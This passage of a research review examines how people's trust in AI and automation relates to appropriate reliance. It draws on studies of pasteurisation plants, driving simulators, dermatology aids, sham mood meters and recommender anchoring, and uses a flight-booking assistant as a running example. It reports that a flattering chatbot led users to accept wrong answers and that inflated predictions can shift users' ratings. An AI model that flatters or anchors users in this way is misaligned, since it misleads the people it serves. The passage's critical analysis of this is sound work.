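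High self-reliance may only mean that a person rarely switches. Someone who switched at random in 35% of disagreements would score about 35% for reliance on the AI and 65% for self-reliance. The two ratios add up to about 100% at any rate of random switching. A total above 100%, such as this traveller's 120%, means that the person switches more often when the advice is right than when it is wrong. The traveller may be judging the advice well, or she may just know which of her own answers are weak.

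By this test, participants in Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment showed little discernment. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI system. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance was 71.87%. Participants therefore switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice, although Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.87% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. When the system highlighted the words its advice was based on, the ratios were somewhat better, at 38.87% and 69.45%. Average trust barely differed (4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them), so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the improvement.

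Experts do not always rely on AI advice appropriately. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) had 223 dermatologists classify images of skin lesions with advice from an AI. When the doctors were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10.04%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (85.6%) and switched in the other 14.4%. They were therefore more likely to switch to wrong advice than to right advice, although an overall measure showed very slightly stronger reliance when the advice was right. Their accuracy still rose by about one percentage point, because there were many more cases where the AI could correct a wrong answer than cases where it could mislead them away from a right one.

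Researchers need to report both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, since a design change can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance, compared with explanations that only listed features. A single score can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but there was no sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

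Telling good advice from bad does not guarantee the best results either. The traveller with the baggage fees gets 70 final answers right. If she had followed the assistant every time, she would have got 80 right, even though her relative self-reliance would have been zero. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, so she would need more than 80 right answers to meet their standard.

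### What the ratios require

The ratios require a first answer from the person, a known correct answer, and advice that the person sees before making a final decision. Baggage fees meet all three requirements, but the Lisbon booking meets none because the traveller had formed no view about layovers, nobody had established what she wanted, and she saw a ticket rather than the guess behind it. Laboratory studies usually ask for a first answer, as did 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

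A researcher could ask the traveller to choose a flight before the assistant buys one, but this would change the behaviour under study. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to commit to an answer first. A study that requires a first answer may therefore underestimate over-reliance in everyday use, when people delegate to avoid choosing.

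A bigger problem arises if a shopper's first choice also serves as the correct answer. Her first choice is then right by definition, so there are no cases where she starts out wrong and receives right advice. Relative AI reliance becomes zero divided by zero, leaving only relative self-reliance, which counts every change of mind as a mistake. A shopper who learns about carbon-fibre plates from an AI agent and then decides she wants them would count as over-reliant. To treat her fairly, researchers need evidence of what she wants other than her first choice.

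### Substitutes for a correct answer

The user's own later choices are one possible check on whether the assistant was right. Researchers can offer the traveller similar flights a month later and see whether she picks the kind the assistant bought. They can also have an AI agent predict her later choices and calculate its match rate, the share it gets right. But people do not always choose consistently, as the users in *DRACULA* showed. Suppose the traveller has two options each time and picks the one she really prefers 90% of the time. If the assistant was right about 80 of 100 bookings, it would appear to be wrong about 26, made up of 18 real errors and 8 good bookings that her later choices happened to contradict. The assistant may also have influenced her later choices.

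Companies already record reversals, such as cancelled bookings, returned goods and edited messages. A reversal is fairly good evidence that something was wrong, though the user's plans may have changed. The absence of a reversal is much weaker evidence that nothing was wrong, since the user may not have been paying attention or may have wanted to avoid the cost of cancelling. Using reversals as the standard for appropriate reliance is also circular. If every booking a user keeps counts as correct, the user can never accept a wrong one, and over-reliance is zero by definition.

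Regret can reveal errors that the user did not reverse. After the trip, a researcher could show the traveller the direct flight that cost €40 more and ask whether she would rather have taken it. By then, the traveller would know what seven hours in Frankfurt were like. But regret also depends on luck. She might regret a stop she would normally have welcomed if a storm closed the airport, or be glad of one she would normally have hated if she met an old friend there.

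Researchers can also ask people to estimate the system's accuracy and pay them for accurate estimates. These estimates are easier to compare with performance than trust scores are. If a traveller says that 97% of her bookings suit her and the true figure is 74%, her estimate is 23 points too high, but it is unclear what trust score out of 7 would match 74% accuracy. Ventura and colleagues showed 418 people in the UK 15 AI predictions about skin lesions. For each prediction, participants rated their trust in it, rated its trustworthiness and estimated its quality, with a bonus for accurate estimates. The researchers then measured calibration as the gap between these judgements and the model's actual performance.

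Participants found it hard to distinguish the three judgements, so their reported trust may have been largely an estimate of accuracy. Their calibration also did not improve steadily over the 15 cases. They saw the predictions but not the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from.

Paying people for accurate beliefs also requires a correct answer to check them against. Ventura and colleagues had known diagnoses, but only the traveller can judge whether the Lisbon ticket suited her. If researchers pay her for correctly estimating how many bookings suited her, and then ask her which ones did, she can earn the bonus by making her answers agree. Provided her preferences are settled, they could prevent this by having her choose flights for a sample of trips in advance, hiding those choices from the assistant, and paying her according to how well her estimate fits them.

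## Experiments on automation whose errors users can see

When a pump misses its setting or a self-driving car leaves its lane, researchers know the machine has failed, and the user can usually tell too. Trust should therefore be most likely to predict appropriate reliance in experiments on machines like these.

### Running a simulated milk plant

In some of the field's best-known experiments, people ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. They could leave the pump on automatic or control it by hand. The researchers introduced faults and asked the operators how much they trusted the automation.

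In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) varied how well a plant's automatic pump worked and how accurately a display reported on it. Operators based their trust mainly on how competent the pump seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even if it didn't affect how well the plant ran. They left the pump on automatic when they trusted it and took over when they didn't. The less they trusted it, the more closely they watched it. An operator could therefore notice a small error and respond before it did any damage.

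Distrust also spread from one function of a component to another in the same component, but not to separate equipment. It is unclear whether an AI assistant's functions are more like those of a single component or like separate equipment, because the user reaches them all through one chat window and may treat them as one machine.

Operators in similar plants regained trust slowly, as Lee and See describe. John Lee found that the effects of both brief and continuous faults were spread over several trials. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) summarises an earlier experiment in which trust partly recovered even if the fault continued.

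Operators were quicker to abandon failing automation than failing manual control. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, report that operators took over by hand when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances made the plant hard to control by hand, very few switched to automatic control, even when staying with manual control led to a catastrophic failure. A user who goes back to booking her own flights after an assistant buys one bad ticket might likewise keep booking them herself, even if the assistant would choose better flights.

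These experiments were small. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists only six operators for each correlation she takes from Muir and Moray. Jieun Lee repeated their experiment with 12 male students and later with engineering students. Trust again recovered once the machine ran without errors, but faults had relatively small effects on trust.

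The replications also differ from the original on what trust is based on. Muir and Moray concluded that operators start with faith in a machine and only later base their trust on finding it dependable and predictable. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting human-machine trust* that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. In Jieun Lee's experiments, the best predictor was dependability, even among untrained users who had just started using the machine.

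### What raises and lowers trust

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer et al., 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trust under different conditions and 16 that reported correlations. On average, the factors studied changed trust by 0.48 standard deviations, a medium effect. In the correlational studies, features of the machine had an average correlation of 0.41 with trust (about 17% of the variance), and features of the person 0.16 (about 3%). The gap was much smaller in the comparisons between conditions, where the effects were 0.53 standard deviations for the machine and 0.49 for the person. There were too few results to estimate the effect of the environment.

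Reliability has the most consistent effect on trust and reliance. In the experiments Patton reviewed, both rose when researchers made a machine more reliable, and in one experiment both rose when researchers changed only what people believed about its reliability. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, found that greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. People also tend to underestimate how reliable a machine is, so a person working with a machine often does no better than the machine would alone, and sometimes does worse.

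People respond differently to different types of error. Parasuraman and Riley observed that false alarms lead people to ignore alerts. When a machine misses real faults, operators start checking for themselves even when it gives no alert. For an assistant, an unnecessary question is something like a false alarm, and a wrong purchase made without asking is something like a miss. The traveller will notice every unnecessary question but may never notice the wrong purchases, so she could easily switch off the questions without ever starting to check the purchases.

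Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, studied risk and the timing of failures with 40 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway, and the drivers could watch YouTube but had to take over if something went wrong. Eight times per drive, they rated their trust out of 7. On the first drive, the weather was sunny and the system worked well. On the second, it rained heavily and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers also told drivers that half their pay depended on how well they drove.

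Average trust fell from 5.72 on the first drive to 3.77 on the second. Drivers took control an average of 3.32 times, up from 1.32, and spent 27% of the time looking at the video, down from 42%. Trust and reliance fell together, but it is hard to say how much of the change was due to risk, because the swerves also made the car look less competent and the risky drive always came second.

On a third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. Trust dropped by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trust was already rising again 10 seconds after the second failure. Attention to the road returned to normal as quickly as it had increased.

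Earlier researchers disagreed about whether early or late failures harm trust more, and Ebinger and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in how trust was measured. People who fill in a questionnaire at the end of a session may give too much weight to a recent failure. Adding up ratings over the whole session can give a late failure too little weight, because only a few low ratings can follow it before the session ends.

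What people know about a machine can also change their trust in it. Ebinger and colleagues cite research in which failures reduced trust less when people had an explanation for them. In a driving experiment that Jieun Lee describes, people who had read an introduction that encouraged trust supervised the car less closely than those who hadn't.

Workload has no consistent effect on trust. Patton compared three experiments and found that a heavier workload raised trust in one, lowered it in another and made no difference in the third. In the last two, people looked at the automation less as their workload increased. Busy people may therefore check a machine less without trusting it more. This is a concern for assistants because people often delegate errands when they are busy.

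The user's own skill matters mainly through self-confidence. In Patton's own experiments, people managed a simulated warehouse or looked for hostile ships, and they used the automation more when their trust in it was high compared with their self-confidence. Among those looking for ships, use also depended on how hard the task felt. Self-confidence can be misplaced, though. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people looking for camouflaged soldiers in photographs were less accurate than a computer aid but still preferred their own judgement.

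### How well trust predicts reliance across people

How much people trust a machine only weakly predicts how much they rely on it. Patton and Wickens found that the average correlation between trust and reliance across people was "quite low". A version of the same review in Patton's dissertation puts the average at 0.15, which means that differences in trust account for only about 2% of the differences in reliance.

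The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and 8 of the 25 were negative. Small samples explain some of the spread, since 10 correlations came from 26 people or fewer. Imprecise trust ratings would also weaken any correlation, and Patton included studies regardless of which questionnaire they used or when people filled it in. But the two largest samples, of 360 people each, gave correlations of only 0.30 and 0.09, so larger samples alone would probably not reveal a close link.

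Trust predicts where people look somewhat better. Three correlations based on eye movements averaged −0.31, meaning that people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less. Trust explained about 10% of the variance. In another experiment, people had to click to see extra information before accepting the machine's suggestion, and those with more trust clicked more often (a correlation of 0.35). Patton suggests that clicking is a different kind of behaviour from glancing because it takes more effort. Checking an assistant's booking is more like clicking, because the traveller has to open an email and perhaps search for other flights.

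*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention Allocation* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments by a group that included NASA researchers. Operators looked at the automation less often when they trusted its performance. The researchers found no such link for trust based on how the automation worked or why its designers built it. If the traveller's trust rests mostly on the maker's description of the product, these results give little reason to expect her trust score to predict how often she checks.

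Küper and colleagues found that trust explained only 5.8% of the variance in dermatologists' reliance on an AI, measured by how far they moved towards its rating of a skin lesion. This is still more than Patton's average. The doctors rated their trust after the task, so some of the link may exist because following the AI's advice led them to report more trust in it.

People may also use advice without giving much thought to whether they should trust it. Love and colleagues had 89 people estimate how much of a pattern was blue or orange, see a machine's estimate and then revise their own. A simple averaging rule best described how most people revised their estimates. They did not give the machine's estimate noticeably more or less weight when it was far from their own. Averaging is a sensible way to combine two estimates of a quantity, but it doesn't work for an either-or choice, such as whether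 a traveller should take a flight with a layover.

### Differences between people and changes within a person

A low correlation between people is compatible with a strong effect of trust on each of them. In this invented example, three operators rate their trust out of 7 before and after a fault:

| Operator | Trust before | Automation use before | Trust after | Automation use after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
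| A | 4 | 70% | 2 | 30% |
| B | 5 | 90% | 3 | 50% |
| C | 6 | 70% | 4 | 30% |

The correlation between trust and use across the three operators is zero both before and after the fault, because A and C use the automation equally often despite their different levels of trust. Yet after the fault, each operator's trust falls by two points and use falls by 40 percentage points. Operator C may trust the machine more than A does but also be more confident about running the plant by hand. Or the two may have the same opinion of the machine but use the rating scale differently.

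Results from the milk plant fit this pattern. For the 18 operators in one of Lee and Moray's experiments, Patton lists three correlations between trust and use, all slightly negative (−0.17 to −0.23). But when John Lee followed operators over time, his model accounted for most of the variance in how much they used the automatic controllers. Not all of that was due to trust, because the model also included self-confidence and each operator's general bias for or against automation, and models of this type use a person's past behaviour to predict what they do next.

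The drivers in the simulator also changed their trust and behaviour together, but this does not always happen. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had 80 people judge whether pictures contained more blue or more orange squares, when the split was 51 to 49. Participants answered, saw an automated aid's answer and could then change their own. Over 300 pictures, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for half the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the others. Participants rated their trust every ten pictures.

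Trust stayed flat in both groups, but reliance changed with the aid's reliability. The share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer rose by roughly 2 percentage points per block of 50 pictures in one group and fell by roughly 3 in the other. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. Participants were not told which answers were correct, and Holland and colleagues suspect they needed that feedback to judge how well they were doing.

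A change in the disagreements could explain how people followed the aid's reliability without trusting it any more or less. Suppose a participant's first answer is right 75% of the time and the aid's errors are unrelated to hers. She is wrong in only a quarter of their disagreements when the aid is 50% reliable, but in all of them when it is 100% reliable. If she is less sure of her wrong answers, she will switch to its answer more often as the aid improves, even if her opinion of it never changes.

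This would help protect people against bad advice, but they must first form their own judgement, which the traveller had not done. The within-person link between trust and reliance does not help her either, because something has to lower her trust before the link can change what she does. A visible fault lowered the operators' and drivers' trust.

### Whether more trust leads to better decisions

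Küper and colleagues also found that doctors who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one. These doctors were also less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong.

Küper and colleagues state that trust explained 24.1% of the variance in the first result and 21% in the second, but these figures are probably correlations (0.241 and 0.21) reported as shares of variance by mistake. With a single predictor, the share of variance can be worked out from the F value, a statistic that the researchers also report:

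share of variance = F ÷ (F + residual degrees of freedom)

Their F values are 13.9 and 10.2, with 222 degrees of freedom, which gives shares of 5.9% and 4.4%. The square roots of these shares are 0.24 and 0.21, which match the printed figures. The same formula gives the correct 5.8% for their overall measure of reliance.

The effects of trust on accuracy nearly cancel out. In the regression, one extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with switching to right advice about 5 percentage points more often and to wrong advice about 7 points more often. Doctors had 1,384 chances to switch to right advice and 569 to switch to wrong advice. If every doctor had one more point of trust, they would gain about 69 right answers and lose about 40. The difference of 29 is about 0.5% of the study's 5,352 decisions. There is a net gain only because the AI was right in 19 of every 24 cases.

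Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found a similar trade-off with a chatbot that was right only half the time. They asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Participants saw the chatbot's answer and could look anything up. People whose trust in chatbots was one standard deviation higher had about 1.7 times the odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was right, and about 0.7 times the odds when it was wrong. Across all the questions, trust had no detectable effect on accuracy.

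Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended far more on the person than on the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened non-AI pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Participants who trusted chatbots more checked less. People had the means to find the chatbot's errors, but they were no more likely to check when it was wrong than when it was right. They did look at more non-AI sources when they thought a question was difficult for the chatbot.

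Checking on ordinary websites was not associated with greater accuracy, but checking with other AI tools was. The researchers had chosen questions on which search results were often misleading, so the result for websites may not apply to web searches in general.

Yazan and colleagues also gave some participants a chatbot that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of participants who used the neutral chatbot, although their accuracy on those questions was not clearly lower. A friendly manner is unrelated to whether an answer is correct, so if it makes people more willing to accept answers, their reliance becomes less appropriate.

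In both experiments, trust made people more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. It did not help them tell the difference, so whether greater trust improved their decisions depended on how often the machine was right. When an assistant acts on inferred preferences, how often it is right is the figure users are least likely to know.

### How beliefs about accuracy spread and change

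Someone who uses an assistant for many tasks also has to judge it separately on each. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people do this. The 240 participants had ten items each in grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. A simulated AI was right on 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the travel items and 90% of the picture items. For each item, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer alongside the correct one and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

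People carried their beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Those whose estimate was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. The AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task made no further difference once the researchers accounted for these beliefs. This is direct evidence that success at one job, such as getting dates right, can raise expectations for another.

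Muir and Moray's operators, by contrast, did not extend their distrust to separate equipment. The results may differ because participants in the newer experiment dealt with what looked like a single AI. If so, an assistant that does everything through one interface makes it harder for users to distinguish what it does well from what it does badly.

Within each task, people moved their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. If the evidence justified lowering an estimate from 80% to 70%, for example, a typical participant would lower it only to about 75%. The researchers based the justified change partly on what each person had said beforehand they would believe after seeing a right or wrong answer. Because people adjusted so slowly, ten items gave them little opportunity to learn how accurate the AI was, even though they saw the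 correct answer every time.

People were more likely to let the AI answer when they believed it was more accurate. In a model that also included self-confidence, someone with a 50% chance of delegating would have about a 55% chance if their estimate of the AI's accuracy were 10 points higher, or about a 46% chance if their confidence in themselves were 10 points higher instead. Believed accuracy was useful for predicting delegation but far from decisive. Biswas and colleagues also found that people who generally trusted automation began each task with higher estimates of the AI's accuracy, before seeing any results.

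### The feedback these experiments gave

The experiments differed in how much participants could find out about the machine's errors:

| Experiment | What participants could find out |
| --- | --- |
| Muir and Moray | How the pump was behaving, from a display that was sometimes inaccurate |
| Ebinger and colleagues | That the car was leaving its lane, as it happened |
| Biswas and colleagues | The correct answer after every item |
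| Love and colleagues | The true proportion of each colour after every estimate |
| Yazan and colleagues | Whatever they chose to look up before answering |
| Küper and colleagues | The AI's overall accuracy beforehand and its individual errors only after the task |
| Holland and colleagues | How the aid's answers compared with their own, but not which were correct |

The traveller's position is closest to that of the participants in the last two experiments, who had to decide without knowing which advice was wrong. But they had more information than she does. They looked at the lesion or the picture and answered before seeing the machine's answer, so they at least knew when they disagreed with it, whereas she may not notice that the assistant has made a guess.

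Biswas and colleagues' travel task shows how much work it takes to give clear feedback about a plan. They constructed the correct answers by hand so that each item had a single itinerary they could verify. Nobody can do this for the Lisbon trip without knowing what the traveller thinks of a seven-hour stop.

Recovered trust is also less reassuring when errors are hidden. In the driving simulator, trust rose again after the swerves because the car was staying in its lane. The traveller's trust could recover after one bad booking only because she didn't notice the next few.

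## Experiments in which a machine tells people what they feel or like

In several experiments, researchers had a system tell people what they felt, what they liked or what kind of person they were, and recorded whether they believed it. People should be better at judging these claims than claims about what a skin lesion is or which country has the most forest per person, because they have evidence about their own mood and taste that the machine lacks.

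### Random mood readings

Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017), in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked 12 people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. As they typed, they saw a moving gauge called the "E-meter", captioned as an algorithm's assessment of how positive or negative their writing was. In fact, the gauge moved at random with each word of more than four letters, drifting slowly up or down over the session.

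The median rating of the meter's accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate", and nearly twice as many people called it accurate as inaccurate. This is weaker evidence of gullibility than it seems, because a meter that drifts up or down at random will match a writer's overall mood about half the time. So even perfect judges would often have called it accurate. With 12 such judges, there is about a one in five chance that 8 or more would do so. Also, four participants were contacts of the researchers, and they tried early versions while the researchers were still fixing problems.

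Some participants gave the meter credit whether or not it responded to their words. One typed "father" and "trust", saw the meter rise both times and concluded that the algorithm associated these words with good things. Another added positive words to a gloomy paragraph, got no response and found this lack of sensitivity "somewhat impressive". Someone else explained a mismatch by saying they hadn't given the meter enough to work with.

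Testing the meter was sensible, but these tests were too short. A meter that moves at random has about a 50% chance of moving the expected way on any one word, so it will pass a two-word test about a quarter of the time. Someone who predicted its direction for ten words and counted the correct predictions would usually have found about five and become suspicious. The traveller with the Lisbon ticket can run at most one such test per booking.

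### Personality profiles and sham predictions

Warshaw, Matthews and colleagues (2015), in *Can an algorithm know the "real you"?*, showed people profiles of their personality and values that a working system had derived from their social media posts. Good Times, a local newspaper, reported that there were 18 volunteers. According to Springer and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2015 study, participants were quick to defer to the system, and one said, "that's who the system says I am". They could correct their profiles but hesitated to, even when they disagreed with them.

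This system was not a sham, so people who accepted their profiles may have been right to do so. Their reluctance to correct the profiles is more worrying. Companies let users edit what an AI assistant has stored about them, but this helps only if users are willing to overrule the assistant.

In a larger experiment, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024, *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*) had 238 people give their date, time and place of birth, take a short personality test and play an investment game with $10,000 of virtual money. Participants then read three predictions about their future investing, supposedly from astrology, a personality analysis and an AI model. The predictions had no basis, because the researchers had written them in advance. Half the participants read that they were rational investors who would earn above-average returns, and the other half read that they were impulsive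 and would earn below-average returns.

People found the flattering version fairly convincing. In the statistical model's reference case, a woman with a bachelor's degree rated the validity of the flattering AI prediction at an estimated 5.10 out of 7. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower than AI, while the personality analysis scored about the same as AI. The unflattering version scored 1.19 points lower, which puts the reference case just below the scale's midpoint. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have contained equally good investors, and much of the gap probably reflects how people like to see themselves.

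Participants also gave the predictions higher ratings for feeling personal than they gave the source for reliability. The estimates for the reference case are about 5.3 and 4.2, respectively. A questionnaire about trust in the system could therefore fail to measure how readily people accept a particular claim about themselves.

People with a more positive attitude to AI were more likely to believe its predictions. Those whose attitude was one standard deviation more positive rated the predictions about 0.35 points higher in validity on average, a far smaller difference than flattery made. Attitude to AI predicted belief in the personality analysis about as well as it predicted belief in the AI's predictions, which suggests that some of these participants tended to agree with statements in general. Neither familiarity with the source of a prediction nor a measure of analytical thinking made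 a detectable difference.

Lee, Amores and colleagues call their findings evidence of "rational superstition", partly because people who believed the AI also tended to believe astrology. But in the examples they print, the three predictions differ only in their opening sentences and then make the same claim about the person's investing, word for word. A careful investor therefore has good reason to agree with all three. The link with paranormal beliefs is harder to explain this way. People whose paranormal beliefs were one standard deviation stronger rated the AI prediction about 0.4 points more valid.

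### What a sham machine can test

A sham machine's random or prewritten output contains no information about the individual, so people who believe it must have been persuaded by something else, such as the label, the wording or a wish to agree. Sham machines are therefore useful for studying what makes a claim persuasive, but less useful for studying appropriate reliance, because they give no accurate output for comparison. For example, two people might both rate a random mood meter 5, but only one of them might rate a working meter higher, at 7. That person can tell the meters apart to some extent, but a study with only the random meter would record the same rating for both people. It also couldn't detect under-reliance.

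The participants' trust was also more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Springer and colleagues had already built models that accurately predicted people's moods from journal entries, so their claims to participants were plausible. Products that claim to analyse their users' writing usually do so. People who believe researchers' false statements about a machine may be trusting the researchers rather than the machine, and they might be more wary of a company that sells airline tickets.

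In both sham experiments, participants only had to say what they believed and lost nothing by being wrong. Their situation was easier than the traveller's in one way, because the machine stated its conclusion and the researchers asked them to assess it.

### Predicted ratings that change people's own ratings

A system's guess can also change what people say they like. Many film and shopping sites show a predicted rating, an estimate of how much a user will like an item. *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) tested the effect of these predictions by having users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, rate films they had rated before. According to Sami's lecture slides, *Explanations and Interface Variations* (2009), users gave the same rating as before about 60% of the time. When the site showed them a false prediction, one point above or below their original rating,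 their new ratings tended to move toward it.

These users were recalling films they had seen some time ago, so the prediction may have filled gaps in their memory. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues avoided this problem in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013) by having people rate something they had just watched or read for the first time. Their earlier paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), describes three such experiments in detail.

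In the first, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Most of them saw an invented prediction that they would rate it either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5. Some saw this before the episode and some after it, and one group read that the system was in the early stages of development. Their average ratings were:

| Prediction shown | Before the episode | After the episode | Before the episode, from an early-stage system |
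| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5 | 3.48 | 3.43 | 3.08 |
| 1.5 | 2.78 | 2.88 | 2.83 |
| Difference | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22. The prediction had much the same effect whether people saw it before or after watching, so it probably influenced how they turned a vague impression into a number rather than how much they enjoyed the episode. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which people start from a number they have seen and adjust too little. It can happen even when the number is plainly irrelevant. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, the number on a wheel of fortune influenced people's estimates of how many African countries were in the United Nations.

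Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how reliable the system seems. If so, trust would influence what people say their tastes are, as well as whether they accept a guess about them. But the evidence for this is thin. The effect was statistically significant for the ordinary system and not for the early-stage one, but that does not show that the two effects differ. The gap between them is 0.45 points with a standard error of about 0.35, so it could easily be due to chance. The 2011 paper also gives the early-stage effect as 0.16 standard deviations, although its averages imply about 0.27.

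The second experiment used a real recommendation system. Its 197 participants watched a show they hadn't seen, and the researchers raised the system's predicted rating by 1.5 points for some and lowered it by 1.5 for others. The two groups' ratings, measured against the original predictions, were 0.52 points apart. People who saw the original prediction gave about the same ratings on average as people who saw none.

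In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes alongside predictions that the researchers had shifted by up to 1.5 points either way. Ratings moved by an average of 0.35 points for each point of shift. The correlation between the shift and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but varied widely, from −0.27 to 0.87.

Recommendations can influence more than ratings. ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, a summary of a talk on this research, reports that recommendations significantly change how much people are willing to pay. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes a field experiment by Aridor and colleagues in which recommendations changed what users expected of films they hadn't seen, and these expectations predicted what they watched.

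### Why a wrong guess can look right afterwards

Companies often judge a recommendation system by comparing its predictions with users' later ratings:

apparent error = predicted rating − later rating

If seeing a prediction moves people's ratings towards it, the apparent error is smaller than the true one. In the joke experiment, a prediction that was 1.5 points too high led people to rate jokes 0.53 points above the system's real forecast. The apparent error was therefore 1.5 − 0.53 = 0.97 points, about a third less than the true error.

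Anchoring seems to hide a consistent bias better than it hides ordinary errors. When people saw the system's real forecasts for jokes, their ratings had a standard deviation of 0.97 around those forecasts, compared with 1.07 for jokes whose forecasts they never saw. If everyone had moved about a third of the way from their own opinion to the forecast, the first figure would have been about 0.7. The comparison is rough because the jokes without a visible forecast always came last. The traveller still has to worry about consistent bias, because an assistant that has wrongly inferred that she doesn't mind long stops will apply that inference to every booking.

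The altered ratings also become data for the next prediction, which Sami notes can make manipulation "(somewhat) self-sustaining". But the error can shrink quickly, because the user's own opinion also shapes each rating. Suppose a system starts with an error of 1.5 points and replaces its prediction each time with the user's latest rating. If 35% of the error carries over into each rating, it falls to about 0.53 after one round, 0.18 after two and 0.06 after three.

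An assistant that never asks for a rating gets no such correction. If it counts every booking the traveller keeps as a success, all of the error carries over. After a year of long layovers, its records would show that the traveller regularly accepts them.

A company could avoid some of this by asking for preferences before showing any prediction. Adomavicius and colleagues did so when they collected the ratings used to train their own system. Changing the display also helps a little. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, the same group found that showing predictions as graphics biased people's ratings less than showing them as numbers, but no design removed the bias.

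A company that earns more from some products than others has a reason to leave the bias in place. It could show inflated predictions for the products that earn it more, get higher ratings for them, and then cite those ratings as proof that its recommendations suit its customers.

### Distrust of algorithms in matters of taste

People do not always accept a machine's judgment of what they feel or like. *Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared algorithms with people at predicting which jokes someone would find funny. In one of its experiments, which Cass Sunstein describes in a Valley News column (2016), 61 pairs of people who had come to a Chicago museum together rated 12 jokes each. Each person then saw four of their partner's ratings and predicted the other eight. An algorithm that used the same four ratings, and had learned from the ratings of 454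 people, made more accurate predictions.

The algorithm's lead over people was modest in at least one comparison, although Sunstein writes that it did "a lot better." *It's No Joke* (2020) quotes a Forbes article by Dina Gerdeman about a version of the experiment with 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, most of whom had known each other for over five years. The algorithm picked the jokes that people found funniest 61% of the time, compared with 57% for humans.

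Participants were still reluctant to rely on the algorithm. Yeomans and colleagues attribute this partly to a belief that human recommendations are easier to understand. People can imagine how a friend would choose a joke for them, but not how a program would do it from four ratings. This is a mild case of under-reliance, since the scores were so close.

The joke results compare the algorithm with another person's guess about someone's taste, not with that person's own judgement. They suggest that an assistant might choose a traveller's flight better than her husband would, but they don't show that it would choose better than she would herself.

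### What makes people believe or doubt a guess

The joke experiments seem to contradict the others because participants were answering a different question. They compared an algorithm with a human adviser, while participants in the mood and investment experiments judged whether a claim about themselves fitted. A person could accept an assistant's description of her tastes and still prefer a friend's restaurant tip to the assistant's.

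Explanation also helps account for the difference, though even a little can be enough. The joke algorithm lost support because people found it hard to understand, while a one-sentence caption was enough for many users of the random mood meter, even though the caption was false. A short explanation can therefore make people more willing to believe a system without helping them judge whether it is right.

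Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, found that transparency undermined people's confidence if they already had an idea of how a system worked, because they fixated on its flaws. Transparency helped people who had no such idea. If an assistant lists every assumption behind a booking, a user who thought it knew her well may be disappointed. Her disappointment is useful if the assistant has been guessing badly, but the list could also put her off an assistant that guesses well.

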